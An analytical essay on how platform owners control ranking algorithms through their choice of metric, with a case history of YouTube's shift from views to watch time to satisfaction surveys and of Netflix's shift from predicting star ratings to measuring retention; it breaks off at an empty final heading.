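# How much control platform owners gain by choosing what their ranking algorithms optimise

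## What an owner sets when choosing a metric

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user of a platform, such as the posts in a social media feed, the next video to play or the rows of films on a streaming service. On the largest platforms, it does this without editors. Machine-learning models trained on records of users' past behaviour estimate how a given user will respond to a given item, and the software places the items with the best estimates at the top. The platform's owner is whoever can decide its objectives, which includes founders, controlling shareholders and the executives who act for them. The owner never sees most of the results but can choose the metric, which is the quantity that the company measures and uses the system to raise, such as clicks, minutes watched, favourable survey answers or the number of users who come back.

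Owners have changed their metrics repeatedly since the early 2010s, usually with a stated purpose such as less clickbait or more conversation among friends. People disagree about how far such changes achieve their purpose. In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, a 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued that engineers have very little control over the effects of ranking systems. Judging that claim requires knowing which parts of a ranking system people set and which parts the system learns from data.

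### From candidate posts to a feed

Ranking starts with a search for candidates, because a platform can't score every post for every user in the time the app takes to open. X (2026), formerly Twitter, described two sources of candidates when it updated the public code for its "For You" feed in May. One is a store of recent posts from accounts the user follows. The other is a search through everybody else's posts. A model turns the user's history and each post into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and picks the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and anything from blocked accounts or with muted words. According to Narayanan, the search leaves a few hundred candidates on a typical platform.

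For each candidate, a model then estimates how likely the user is to take each of several actions. X listed fifteen in May, from liking, replying and reposting to blocking the author and reporting the post. Such actions, together with the time a user spends on an item, make up engagement. Meta says in its public explanation of Facebook's Feed that it uses over 100 prediction models, and some of them predict opinions instead of behaviour. For example, Facebook asks users whether a post was "worth your time" (an item-level survey) and uses the answers to predict which other posts people will find worthwhile.

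These predictions are rough. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes a day-long workshop with people from seven large platforms and several universities. One platform there reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual survey answers. Predictions of behaviour often miss too. Narayanan puts the chance that a user engages with a recommended post at under 1 per cent on most platforms and a little over 5 per cent on TikTok. The models are useful across very many users and posts, but much less so for any single prediction.

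A formula called the value model turns the predictions into one score per post, and the software sorts the posts by score. Fixed rules then adjust the order. X lowers the score of each further post by the same author. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, one reader's analysis of the code that X published in August 2026, reports that an author's second post kept 62.5 per cent of its score and the third 43.75 per cent, while a post from an account the user did not follow kept 75 per cent. Meta avoids showing several posts in a row from one Group or Page, and it reduces the reach of posts that its models predict to be problematic. Advertisements are added last.

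### What people still set by hand

Engineers once made more of these decisions themselves. In 2010 Facebook ordered its feed with a formula called EdgeRank, which Narayanan describes as almost entirely manual. It multiplied a score for how close the user was to the poster by a number for the type of item, then reduced the result according to the item's age. Engineers wrote the closeness formula and decided that a photo should count for more than text. Machine learning later replaced such judgements. If one user responds to photos and another to events, the model learns this from each user's history. X went further, announcing in May 2026 that it had removed "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics" from its feed.

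People still choose which actions the models predict and how much each action counts. They also write the filters and rules, which give an owner real power because they can bar or demote a whole class of content. But the metric is the only general instruction the owner still gives the system, since it affects every comparison between posts and not only the posts that meet a rule's condition.

Narayanan traces this to two convictions common among platform engineers. They want the system to be neutral between kinds of content, except content that breaks or nearly breaks the rules, and they believe they can learn what users want better from data than by guessing. Engineers who hold both convictions will be reluctant to specify which kinds of post should do well. They find it more natural to change what the system maximises and accept whichever posts do well as a result.

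### The weighted sum

In its simplest form the value model is a weighted sum:

score = (weight 1 × probability of action 1) + (weight 2 × probability of action 2) + …

The company sets a weight for each action, a number that determines how much the model's predicted probability of that action counts. The probabilities differ for every pairing of user and post.

An invented example shows how weights can affect ranking. Post A is a pleasant photograph that many people would like but few would comment on. Post B is an opinion that fewer people would like but more would comment on.

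| | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score with weights 1 and 1 | Score with weights 1 and 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Post B | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.49 |

With equal weights, A ranks higher. With a comment worth fifteen likes, B scores almost twice as much as A, although the posts, the user and the predictions are the same. The order flips when the comment weight passes 3, where both posts score 0.13, so neither raising the weight from 1 to 2 nor raising it from 15 to 50 would change this pair's order. How much a new weight changes a real feed depends on how many pairs of posts are close to the weight at which their order flips, and nobody can tell that from the formula alone. In a plain sum, only the ratio between weights affects the order, so multiplying both by ten leaves it unchanged.

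Weights can also be negative. Suppose the user has a 0.002 chance of reporting post B and no chance of reporting A. With a weight of −150 on reports, B's score drops by 0.30 to 0.19, and B falls behind A again. The weight is much larger than a like's weight of 1 because reports are so rare that a small weight would rarely affect the order. As JOPR points out about X, the weights multiply the probability that this particular viewer will act, so a large negative weight does not mean that one report from somebody else cancels 150 likes.

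Production formulas are longer. Cunningham and colleagues describe the core of these formulas as a weighted sum of engagement predictions, often with hundreds of further terms or with weights that vary by context. Facebook's 2018 formula for "meaningful social interactions" had this form. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* noted that platforms in general also change their weights often. X published its weights in August 2026, and a user named Mick, who keeps a running commentary on the code called *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, has since listed five successive values for one of them.

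### Four meanings of "maximise"

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels at which a company can pursue a metric, and the common claim that a platform "maximises engagement" can be true at one level and false at another.

| Level | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Topline objective | A goal for the whole company or for a team | Daily active users |
| Holdback objective | A team's goal over 6 to 12 months, measured against users who did not get the new features | Difference in daily active users between the two groups |
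| Launch objective | The result of a test, typically 1 to 2 weeks long, that informs the decision to release a change | Difference in clicks |
| Value function objective | A term inside the ranking formula | Predicted probability of a click |

The users without the new features are a holdout group, the company's main protection against misjudging slow effects. Daily active users, the example of a topline metric, measures retention, or whether people keep coming back.

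An owner normally sets the goal at the top of this table. Engineers translate it into tests and formulas, and each translation can go wrong. Facebook once gave a random group of users a feed with fewer of the ranking terms that push down low-quality posts. The largest effect came from dropping the terms against clickbait and "ad farms". After one month those users were more active by most measures, with about 0.4 per cent more posts viewed, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. A two-week launch test would therefore have favoured removing the quality terms. YouTube saw a similar reversal over a shorter period when it demoted "trashy" or tabloid-style videos. Watch time was down 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but by three months it had risen above that of the holdout group. Cunningham and colleagues report both cases, drawing on leaked documents and a journalist's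 book for Facebook and on an executive's account for YouTube.

The workshop participants knew of no agreed way to calculate which weights maximise a goal such as retention. Experiments give trustworthy answers, but each combination of weights needs a large, long test, so a company can try only a few. Records of past behaviour are plentiful but misleading. For example, users who comment a lot may return more often because they were keener to begin with, not because the feed showed them posts to comment on. Platforms therefore set weights with only partial knowledge of how those weights affect the goal.

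At YouTube, software has begun to do part of the work of turning the owner's goals into a reward for the algorithm. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents built on Google's Gemini language models that write changes to the video recommender, train the changed models and test them on live traffic. The recommender learns to predict a single reward over a user's session, so the priorities that an owner would set through the weights in a weighted sum are set in the definition of the reward. The agents rewrite that definition too. In one launch, an agent multiplied the existing reward by a new factor for whether the user was actively engaging with content on the site. This raised the metric for that part of YouTube by 0.17 per cent and the metric for YouTube as a whole by 0.05 per cent.

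People gave these agents a list of live metrics in order of importance, together with guardrails such as a 1 per cent cap on the rise in another metric. They also supplied the initial research idea and reviewed the test results. *RecHarness* (2026), a paper on a similar system, lists several more projects in which language models do the work of recommendation engineers. Where this becomes normal, owners choose the ranked list of goals instead of the weights. Even then, improving a local metric can fail to improve results for the whole site. One of the agents' changes to YouTube's model architecture raised the local metric by 0.12 per cent, but the estimated change for YouTube as a whole was −0.02 per cent, too small to distinguish from zero. The extra viewing in one part of the site may have replaced viewing in another.

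### Proxies and Goodhart's law

At all four levels, the owner wants something it cannot measure directly or soon enough, usually satisfied users, a healthy business over many years, or a better-informed public. A ranking system cannot use these goals to decide which of two posts to show someone now, but it can use engagement, which is recorded as soon as the user clicks, watches or scrolls past a post. Engagement is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for an outcome that is hard to measure. Watch time is a proxy for satisfaction, and so is a survey answer, though a closer one.

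Wang and colleagues formalise the problem in two stages. Let Φ stand for everything the engineers choose, including the reward. Training produces a model θ*(Φ), the one that best fits the proxy under those choices. The company then looks for the Φ that maximises M(θ*(Φ)), where M is the live metric it cares about. Training optimises only the proxy, and the company learns the effect on M days or weeks later. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model can improve on a poorly defined reward and leave users less satisfied. YouTube can observe M, but they treat satisfaction itself as a hidden quantity behind it.

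Proxy drift is the widening of the gap between a proxy and the intended outcome when a system optimises the proxy or the people it ranks try to raise it. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone relies on it for control. The British economist Charles Goodhart formulated the law in 1975 in writing about monetary policy. Comments may be a good sign of a worthwhile post until a platform ranks by them, which can weaken the link in two ways. The ranking system selects the posts with the most extreme comment rates, and an unusually large share of these may have drawn comments by provoking people. Authors also see which posts spread and write more like them. In the example above, an author who has noticed the weight of 15 might write a post C, with a 0.01 chance of a like and a 0.06 chance of an angry comment. It scores 0.91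 and beats both A and B. The feed has then moved away from what the owner intended, even though the prediction is accurate and the owner chose the weight.

In August, Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) summarised a Stanford-led study which found that X's feed wrongly treats outrage as interest. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, responded that the model predicting replies had been the largest source of the problem and that X had since changed its weighting, according to Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (2026).

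There is broad evidence that engagement and quality diverge, but some of it is hard to interpret. Many of the workshop participants in Cunningham and colleagues had found what they described as large negative correlations between the two on their own platforms. An internal Facebook analysis found that the posts with the very highest reach were more likely than average to strike users as "bad for the world". Cunningham and colleagues also warn that a platform that ranks by both engagement and quality shows posts that are strong in at least one of them, so the two can be negatively correlated among the posts people see even if they are unrelated in the whole pool. In the 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram, a mostly chronological feed showed users more material from untrustworthy sources than the normal ranking did, 70 per cent more on Facebook and 20 per cent more on Instagram. The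 normal ranking already contained quality terms, so those results concern engagement ranking with quality corrections added, and they are some evidence that the corrections work.

### Three questions for every case

Whether a choice of metric gave its owner control comes down to three questions, and the evidence for each is of a different kind.

Whether the change affected behaviour is the easiest question to answer, because platforms run experiments all the time. Ranking itself clearly affects behaviour. In the 2020 experiments, people who were moved to the mostly chronological feed spent 20 per cent less time on Facebook and 10 per cent less on Instagram over the following three months. Changing the metric within a ranked feed is a smaller intervention. Most tests also measure only viewers' behaviour, so they miss how authors and advertisers adapt, which causes much of the drift.

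A rise in the chosen metric cannot show whether behaviour moved towards the owner's stated purpose, because the system was built to raise that metric. Checking that requires a separate measure, such as a survey or a quality rating, and such measures get weaker as the purpose gets broader. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes typically shift well-being or political polarisation by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months, too little for most experiments to detect. An internal Facebook document described measures of user sentiment as often too noisy to guide everyday product decisions. One platform at the workshop advised aiming narrowly. It said that reducing unwanted contact from strangers for teenagers was possible but that raising general well-being was quite difficult.

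To detect and correct a metric's failures, an owner needs a measure independent of the metric, a comparison that runs long enough, and a willingness to accept a lower score on the metric when the two measures conflict. Facebook learned from a long-running test that sending more notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year. Based on a two-week test, sending more would have looked like the better choice. Narayanan argues that even the longest test would miss some failures. If a feed damages democratic politics, for example, the damage affects the test group and the comparison group alike, so comparing them would not reveal it.

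## YouTube: from clicks to watch time to satisfaction surveys

YouTube, which Google bought in 2006, ranked its recommendations by views in 2011 and by watch time from March 2012. From about 2015 it also took account of how satisfied viewers said they were. Most of what outsiders know about these changes comes from Cristos Goodrow, the engineer who took charge of search and recommendations in 2011. He argued for the switch to watch time and then led the effort to increase watch time. His accounts are detailed, but he is describing his own work.

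### Ranking for views

In 2011 YouTube introduced a machine-learning system for recommendations and set it to maximise the number of views. Views rose a lot, but Goodrow told Shubhi Tandon of Businessworld that when his team looked at individual visits, some of those with more views seemed to be the worst for the viewer. One user had searched for a boxing match. The top result had a thumbnail of the fight, but the video showed somebody talking about it. The user clicked on four videos before finding the fight. The system tended to show more wrong videos because each one added a view, which counted as a success.

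Uploaders exploited the same weakness. Women known as "reply girls" posted responses to popular videos, copied the originals' tags so that their own videos would appear alongside, and used thumbnails that showed cleavage. Soon after the switch to watch time, Goodrow told WNYC, the New York public radio station, that the reply girls were only part of the reason for the change, which his team had been working on since the previous year.

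YouTube discovered the problem because its engineers examined what happened during visits. The metric itself gave no warning, since it was going up.

### The argument for watch time

In September 2011 Goodrow sent YouTube's leaders an email with the subject line "Watch time, and only watch time". *Stretch*, Wojcicki and Goodrow's chapter in John Doerr's book *Measure What Matters* (2018), describes the dispute that followed. Many people at Google objected, because its search engine existed to send users to their destination as quickly as possible. Goodrow replied with a hypothetical example in which someone searches YouTube for how to tie a bow tie. One video teaches it precisely in a minute. Another is ten minutes long and full of jokes, and the viewer may or may not be able to tie a bow tie by the end. Goodrow wanted to rank the longer video first.

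Goodrow had a strong argument that time spent is better evidence than a click that a video was what the viewer wanted, because people abandon misleading videos. But he also held that viewers are "by definition" happier watching part of a long video than all of a short one. If that is a definition, no evidence can count against it, and a viewer who leaves entertained but with the bow tie still untied counts as a success.

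YouTube had commercial reasons too. In August 2012 it explained in *YouTube Now: Why We Focus on Watch Time* that people watched over 4 billion hours a month on the site, but that the average household also watched several hours of television a day, so YouTube had a lot of growing to do to become the most important medium in people's lives. But Goodrow expected the change to cost money in the short run, because advertisements ran only before videos and people who started fewer videos would see fewer of them.

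It took him six months to win the argument. YouTube released the new ranking on 15 March 2012, and views fell about 20 per cent in one day, according to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015). The company had expected a large fall and kept the change. Goodrow recalled alternating between pride and panic until the data showed that just as many people were visiting and watch time was rising. Tandon reports that the rise was the second largest in YouTube's history, after the one that followed its adoption of Google's search technology.

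Such a large drop on the day of the release leaves little doubt that the metric changed what people watched. Most videos with misleading thumbnails and titles also began to disappear, which was one of YouTube's aims. Some of their makers called YouTube to complain. One had quit his job to make such videos and feared he could no longer pay his mortgage.

Other creators were adapting by August, some by shortening their videos so that viewers would finish a larger share of each one, and some by lengthening them to gain more watch time. YouTube told them that neither tactic would necessarily work, because it valued a video by how much it added to the whole viewing session, including what the viewer watched next.

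The effect on retention is less clear. Cunningham and colleagues write that YouTube reported a long-term increase in retention after the switch, citing Goodrow's 2021 post *On YouTube's recommendation system*. That post gives the 20 per cent fall in views but no figure for retention.

### A billion hours a day

In November 2012 Shishir Mehrotra, who ran the technical side of YouTube, announced a new main goal of a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016, ten times the 2012 level. YouTube reached it a few months early.

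| Date | Hours watched | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| August 2012 | Over 4 billion a month, or about 130 million a day | YouTube |
| December 2014 | Over 300 million a day | The New York Times, cited by Business Insider |
| July 2015 | Over 500 million a day | An unnamed source of Business Insider |
| Autumn 2016 | 1 billion a day | Wojcicki and Goodrow |

The metric probably explains only part of this growth. At about the time of the Business Insider article, Tandon reported that hours watched were growing by 60 per cent a year and daily viewers by 40 per cent. If both figures cover the same period, time per viewer rose by only about 14 per cent, and most of the increase came from a larger audience. Viewing on mobile devices was doubling every year. Susan Wojcicki, who became YouTube's chief executive in 2014, saw more room for growth in attracting new users than in persuading teenage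 boys to watch twice as much.

Inside the company, the goal had a clearer effect. Goodrow writes that once it was in place, his colleagues never did anything without measuring the impact on watch time. In 2016 alone, engineers found about 150 improvements, some of which added as little as 0.2 per cent to watch time. Even 150 improvements of that size would compound to an increase of about 35 per cent.

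Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, played little part in choosing this metric. They supported the goal in public, but Goodrow notes that they were not closely involved in YouTube's business and could not be certain it was the best course. Wojcicki inherited the goal and could have gone back to views or moved towards revenue. She kept it, although she feared that such a black-and-white target could do harm if YouTube managed it badly. The owners' control here was mainly the power to back or drop a metric that an engineering manager had proposed.

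Goodrow announced the milestone in *You know what's cool?* (2017) and wrote that the billion hours represented people's enjoyment of the videos. By then YouTube had already begun to measure enjoyment separately from watch time.

### How watch time entered the models

To rank videos by watch time, YouTube had to predict how long a user would watch each one if they clicked on it. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) described a method that needed only a small change to a model of clicks. Ordinary logistic regression estimates the odds of a click (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not). YouTube instead used weighted logistic regression, which in training weighted each clicked example by the time the user spent watching and gave each unclicked example a weight of one.

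Suppose that YouTube shows videos N times and gets k clicks, and that the viewer watches for a time Tᵢ after click i. The model then learns these odds:

odds = (T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₖ) / (N − k)

The average watch time per showing, E[T], is the same total divided by N. If P is the share of showings that lead to a click, the odds equal E[T] / (1 − P). Because P is small, the odds are close to E[T], so YouTube could rank videos directly by the odds.

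Two invented videos, each shown 1,000 times, illustrate the difference this makes.

| | Clicks | Minutes watched per click | Total minutes | Learned odds | Minutes per showing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading video | 100 | 0.5 | 50 | 50 / 900 = 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Accurate video | 40 | 5 | 200 | 200 / 960 = 0.21 | 0.20 |

Ranking by clicks puts the misleading video first, while ranking by expected watch time puts the accurate one first, because its expected watch time is about four times as high. Clicks still matter when ranking by watch time, since a video has to be opened to be watched. A lurid thumbnail therefore still helps if the video holds the viewer's attention.

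By 2019 the model that chose the next video had several targets. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2019) divides them into engagement targets, such as clicks and time spent, and satisfaction targets, such as likes, dismissals and users' ratings of recommendations. The system combined its predictions for all the targets into one score by what the paper calls weighted multiplication, and engineers tuned the weights by hand to get the best results on both engagement and satisfaction.

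When a formula multiplies predictions together, one prediction close to zero pulls the whole score towards zero, whereas in a weighted sum a high prediction for watching can make up for a very poor predicted rating. The weights in a product usually act as powers, so a weight of 2 squares a prediction and makes differences in it count for more.

When one network predicts several things, what helps it predict clicks may make it worse at predicting ratings. To limit this, Zhao and colleagues divided part of the network into "experts" and based each prediction on its own mixture of them. In live tests on YouTube, a version with eight experts raised time spent on recommended videos by 0.45 per cent and survey ratings by 3.07 per cent compared with a smaller conventional network. A conventional network as large as the new one raised them by only 0.1 and 1.89 per cent. Engagement and satisfaction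 rose together, so the model's limitations caused at least some of the apparent conflict between them.

Zhao and colleagues also corrected for the ranking's own effect on clicks. People tend to click on whatever is at the top of a list, so a model trained on clicks partly learns the previous model's rankings instead of users' preferences. A small additional network estimated the effect of position so that it could be separated from those preferences, which raised engagement by 0.24 per cent.

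The paper does not give the weights, so outsiders cannot tell how much viewing time YouTube would give up for a better rating. Software has since taken over part of this tuning. For example, agents now rewrite the recommender's reward.

### Surveys and demotions

In his 2021 post, Goodrow conceded that "not all watchtime is equal", recalling that he had sometimes stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. Wojcicki made the same point by comparing two ten-minute videos, which produce equal watch time but may not leave the viewer equally happy. According to their chapter, YouTube began to include satisfaction in its recommendations in 2015, although a spokeswoman later dated the change to 2016.

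YouTube's main tool was a survey that asked users to rate a video they had watched from one to five stars. It also asked for reasons, such as whether a highly rated video had been inspirational or meaningful. Only videos rated four or five stars counted towards what the company called "valued watchtime". Few people answer such surveys, so YouTube trained a model on the answers to predict how every other user would respond. It checked the predictions against some answers it had kept out of the training data.

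That check can show that a model predicts survey answers badly, but not that the survey asks for the wrong thing. Bergen and Shaw (2019), in *YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'*, reported an objection of this kind from Becca Lewis, a Stanford researcher, that fans of extreme channels will rate them highly because they like what they watch. Lewis found over 30 times as many likes as dislikes on five recent videos from Red Ice TV, a channel that critics accused of promoting white supremacy. Feedback can also be misleadingly negative. In December 2018, huge numbers of users disliked YouTube's own review of the year to protest against its policies.

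Goodrow accepted part of this objection. He wrote that someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat, but YouTube still does not want to recommend it. The company therefore overrides both watch time and satisfaction for news and information. People in many countries rate videos and channels according to published guidelines, and YouTube uses models to extend their judgements to the whole site. It promotes the sources it classes as authoritative and demotes "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules.

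After YouTube began these demotions in 2019, US watch time on borderline videos that it recommended from channels the viewer did not subscribe to fell by 70 per cent. This is a large drop, but it covers only a narrow category of viewing and excludes any harmful videos that YouTube's own classifier missed.

YouTube had already accepted a loss of watch time when it demoted tabloid-style videos. In 2015 staff noticed that such videos were appearing on users' homepages. One, "World's Worst Parents", had a thumbnail of a baby in a pot on a stove. YouTube stopped recommending them, and watch time fell by half a per cent, a significant loss when its engineers were looking for gains of 0.2 per cent. YouTube kept to its decision, and watch time later rose. Goodrow attributed the rise to people seeking out more satisfying videos once the gruesome ones were harder to find.

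His 2021 post reports only the favourable part of this result, a rise of 0.5 per cent over two and a half months compared with no demotion. The two accounts agree on the direction of the eventual result, but neither gives the size of the test or its margin of error. YouTube corrected a metric's failure before knowing that the correction would benefit the company, but the case shows less about what it would do if the loss were large or permanent.

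In 2019 Bergen and Shaw reported that YouTube had introduced two internal metrics in the previous two years, after a series of scandals and an advertiser boycott. One counted all the time people spent on YouTube, including time spent reading and writing comments. The other, "quality watch time", was supposed to identify videos that did more than hold people's attention. Both influenced recommendations, search results, advertising and payments to creators, but YouTube had not settled how to calculate quality watch time.

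### Extreme and regretted videos

Critics inside and outside YouTube told Bergen and Shaw that the focus on watch time had rewarded outlandish and offensive videos. This is plausible, since such videos can hold attention without leaving viewers better informed or glad they watched. It is much harder to establish how often this happened and how much the metric contributed.

Between July 2020 and May 2021, volunteers for Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets Report* flagged 3,362 videos they wished they had not watched, most often for misinformation, violence, hate speech or spam. YouTube had recommended the video in 71 per cent of the reports. Mozilla, the non-profit organisation behind the Firefox browser, concluded that the algorithm was the problem.

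The 71 per cent is weak evidence for that conclusion. YouTube estimated in 2018 that recommendations drove about 70 per cent of all watch time, according to the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US organisation that monitors extremism. If Mozilla's volunteers watched YouTube in the usual way, recommended videos made up about the same share of their regrets as of their viewing. Mozilla's report also included a better comparison, which found that volunteers were 40 per cent more likely to flag a recommended video than one they had searched for. But people who volunteer for such a project may not be typical viewers, and people who search for a video have a more definite idea of what they want than people who click on a suggestion.

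Other researchers have audited the recommender by repeatedly feeding it chosen inputs and recording what it recommends. Some use "sock puppets", automated accounts that imitate users, as in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023). The audits' findings conflict. Ribeiro and colleagues (2020) reported that recommendations could lead to extremist content, whereas Ledwich and Zaitsev (2019) found that they favoured popular mainstream videos over niche ones.

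Studies of real users have found less cause for alarm. Brookings' *Echo chambers, rabbit holes, and ideological bias* reported that recommendations did not lead the great majority of users towards extreme content, though they slightly narrowed the ideological range of what people saw. The ADL's study found that most of the viewing of extremist channels came from people who already scored high on racial resentment.

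These findings are compatible. Following chains of recommendations shows where the system can lead, while records of real users show where people usually go. Recommendations can lead to extremist videos even if few people follow them there, and even a small share of YouTube's users is a very large number of people. But none of this work isolates the effect of watch time, because it all dates from 2019 or later, after YouTube had added satisfaction to its ranking, and no outsider could run the same recommender with a different metric.

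YouTube replies that extreme content does not serve its interests. According to Goodrow's 2021 post, surveys show that most viewers do not want borderline recommendations, and many advertisers refuse to appear beside such videos. He also wrote that YouTube had seen no evidence that borderline videos were more engaging on average, and gave the example that videos claiming the Earth is flat get far fewer views on average than videos saying it is round. Mark Zuckerberg, by contrast, wrote in 2018 that engagement on Facebook rises as content approaches the limit of what the rules allow, even when people say afterwards that they dislike it.

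That average doesn't refute the criticism, because a personalised recommender compares videos for one viewer at a time. A video that bores almost everyone can still have the highest expected watch time for the few people it fascinates. The demotions are better evidence for YouTube's position, because they show the company acted against some of this content.

### What YouTube says it maximises now

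In February 2026, YouTube's help page for creators said its algorithm aimed to help viewers find videos they want to watch and to "maximize long-term viewer satisfaction". Another help page lists the signals used for recommendations and says YouTube surveys viewers to measure their satisfaction, in addition to tracking watch time. Todd Beaupré, who works on recommendations at YouTube, said in 2025 that the company tries to understand how viewers "feel about the time they're spending", according to Search Engine Journal. Click rates and watch time remain important.

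Satisfaction in this sense is still a proxy. YouTube infers it from likes, dislikes, survey answers and similar feedback, most of which people give during or soon after a visit. A viewer may give a video five stars at midnight and regret the lost sleep in the morning, but the rating will not reflect that regret.

Mozilla disputes YouTube's description of itself and argues that the company still puts engagement ahead of people's well-being, citing a 2019 paper by Google engineers. But Zhao and colleagues' paper from that year describes both engagement and satisfaction targets. The weights that determine which target prevails when they conflict are unpublished.

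The same disagreement reached a Los Angeles court in February 2026, in a trial over whether social media harms children. Goodrow testified that YouTube "is not designed to maximise time", and a lawyer showed him company documents that treated engagement as a priority, according to The Star's *YouTube exec says goal was viewer value not addiction* (2026). He added that the recommendations were not working well if users had to scroll a lot. The trial ended in March, and YouTube has appealed the verdict, as Huamani (2026) reported in *YouTube appeals verdict, argues it isn't a social media platform*.

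Goodrow's statement is hard to reconcile with his own email and the billion-hour goal as a description of 2012 to 2016. It may be accurate for 2026. Checking that would require either the current weights or a recent experiment in which a change raised satisfaction but permanently lowered watch time, and YouTube's decision on whether to keep that change.

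## Netflix: from predicting star ratings to keeping subscribers

Netflix began by posting DVDs to subscribers and added streaming in 2007. While DVDs were its main business, it chose recommendations largely by predicting how many stars, from one to five, a subscriber would give a film. It now judges its recommender by whether subscribers stay. Netflix made this change gradually, unlike YouTube in 2012. Its engineers have published much of the reasoning and mathematics behind the change, but few of the commercial figures.

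### The Netflix Prize

In October 2006 Netflix offered $1 million to the first team that could predict ratings 10 per cent more accurately than its own software, Cinematch. It released about 100 million ratings that some 480,000 subscribers had given to nearly 18,000 films, and withheld others to score the entries.

The contest measured accuracy by root mean squared error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual ratings. An invented example with two films and two models shows what RMSE leaves out.

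| | Film X | Film Y | Average squared error | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual rating | 5 | 4 | | |
| Model A's prediction | 4.4 | 4.5 | (0.36 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.305 | 0.55 |
| Model B's prediction | 4.0 | 3.0 | (1 + 1) / 2 = 1 | 1.00 |

Model A would win the contest easily, but it puts the films in the wrong order. Model B's predictions are a full star too low for both films, yet it still recommends the right one. A recommender mainly has to put the top of the list in the right order, so a low RMSE was only a proxy for good recommendations, even for a company that wanted to rank films by rating.

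Cinematch had an RMSE of 0.9525 on the scoring data, which put the target at 0.8572, less than a tenth of a star lower. Competitors took almost three years to reach it. BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, a merger of three teams, won in 2009 with 0.8567, a 10.06 per cent improvement on Cinematch. A rival team matched that score but submitted its entry 20 minutes later.

Kellogg Insight's *What Lures Netflix Viewers?* (2026) credits the win to matrix factorization, which learns embeddings for users and films from past ratings and predicts a high rating where the two match well. The winning entry blended it with hundreds of other models, and Netflix never deployed the whole blend. It had already adopted two methods from the team that led after the first year, whose entry combined 107 algorithms. These were matrix factorization and the restricted Boltzmann machine, a simple neural network that learns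 which ratings tend to occur together.

Two Netflix engineers, Xavier Amatriain and Justin Basilico, explained the decision in 2012. Together the two methods had an RMSE of 0.88, about three-quarters of the way from Cinematch's score to the target. Netflix had to rebuild them to handle more than 5 billion ratings instead of 100 million. It also tested some of the later methods, but the extra accuracy did not seem worth the engineering work.

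Netflix was still using algorithms from the contest to predict ratings in 2015, according to *The Netflix Recommender System* (Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, 2015). By then, though, the predicted rating was one of several facts that might appear beside a title, along with its awards and cast. *Deep learning for recommender systems*, a 2021 account of Netflix's experience by Steck, Baltrunas and colleagues, reports that one of the contest methods, the restricted Boltzmann machine, was unstable in training and so hard to adapt to anything except predicting ratings.

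### Why stars stopped being the target

In the DVD business, a rating was the main sign that a subscriber had watched the film. Streaming let Netflix record what each subscriber watched, when, on which device and how intensively, and which recommendations they had seen but not played.

Ratings were also a poor guide to what people would choose. In 2017, when Netflix replaced stars with thumbs up and thumbs down, its vice-president of product, Todd Yellin, said that subscribers would give documentaries five stars and silly films three, but watch the silly films more often. Both ratings may be honest, since a tired viewer can admire a documentary and still not want to watch one that night. The gap between ratings and viewing matters because Netflix's research suggested that a typical member loses interest after 60 to 90 seconds of choosing.

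In 2015 all of Netflix's revenue came from monthly fees, and members could easily cancel. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, who was then the company's chief product officer, therefore also considered maximising revenue through changes to the product to be "fairly equivalent" to maximising the value members got from it.

This is a better argument than most platforms can make for their metrics, but retention responds only to members who might otherwise leave. A change that makes Netflix much better for members who would have stayed anyway adds nothing to retention. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt expected such members to bring in new subscribers by recommending Netflix to friends, but they had no reliable way to measure that.

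### From old data to live tests

Netflix first tests a new algorithm on past data. Engineers might take 100 variants of a ranking algorithm, train them on data up to two days ago, and have each one rank the catalogue for a sample of members. They then check where each variant placed the videos those members played in the last two days. One common measure is the reciprocal of the position, so a played video scores 1/4 in fourth place and 1 in first place.

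This method has a weakness: members could only respond to the recommendations they saw, so a variant that would have shown them something very different and better gets no credit. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt admitted that these offline results predicted live results less well than they wanted, and used them mainly to decide which variants to test on members.

In a live test, Netflix randomly assigns members to the current algorithm or to one of perhaps five to ten variants, usually for two to six months. It then checks whether members used the changed part of the service more, whether they watched more overall, and whether more of them kept their subscriptions. Many variants increase only the use of the changed part, sometimes because they draw viewing away from other parts of Netflix.

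Netflix trusted these tests over people's intuitions. For *House of Cards*, people tended to prefer a list of similar titles that included the original version of the show, but a list that leaned more towards popular titles did better in the tests. Netflix also rejected some measures that looked sensible, such as how quickly a member presses play, because a shorter time could mean either that the choices were better or that the member had too little information to skip a bad one.

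Viewing time was also biased towards long series, because a viewer who discovers one can spend several weeks watching it. Counting the number of different titles played favours films instead.

Netflix also used viewing to check retention results. When a test showed better retention without more viewing, Netflix suspected chance and repeated the test, and the gain usually disappeared. This was reasonable given how noisy retention is, but it meant that changes that kept people subscribed without making them watch more needed more evidence than other changes.

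### What the recommender is worth

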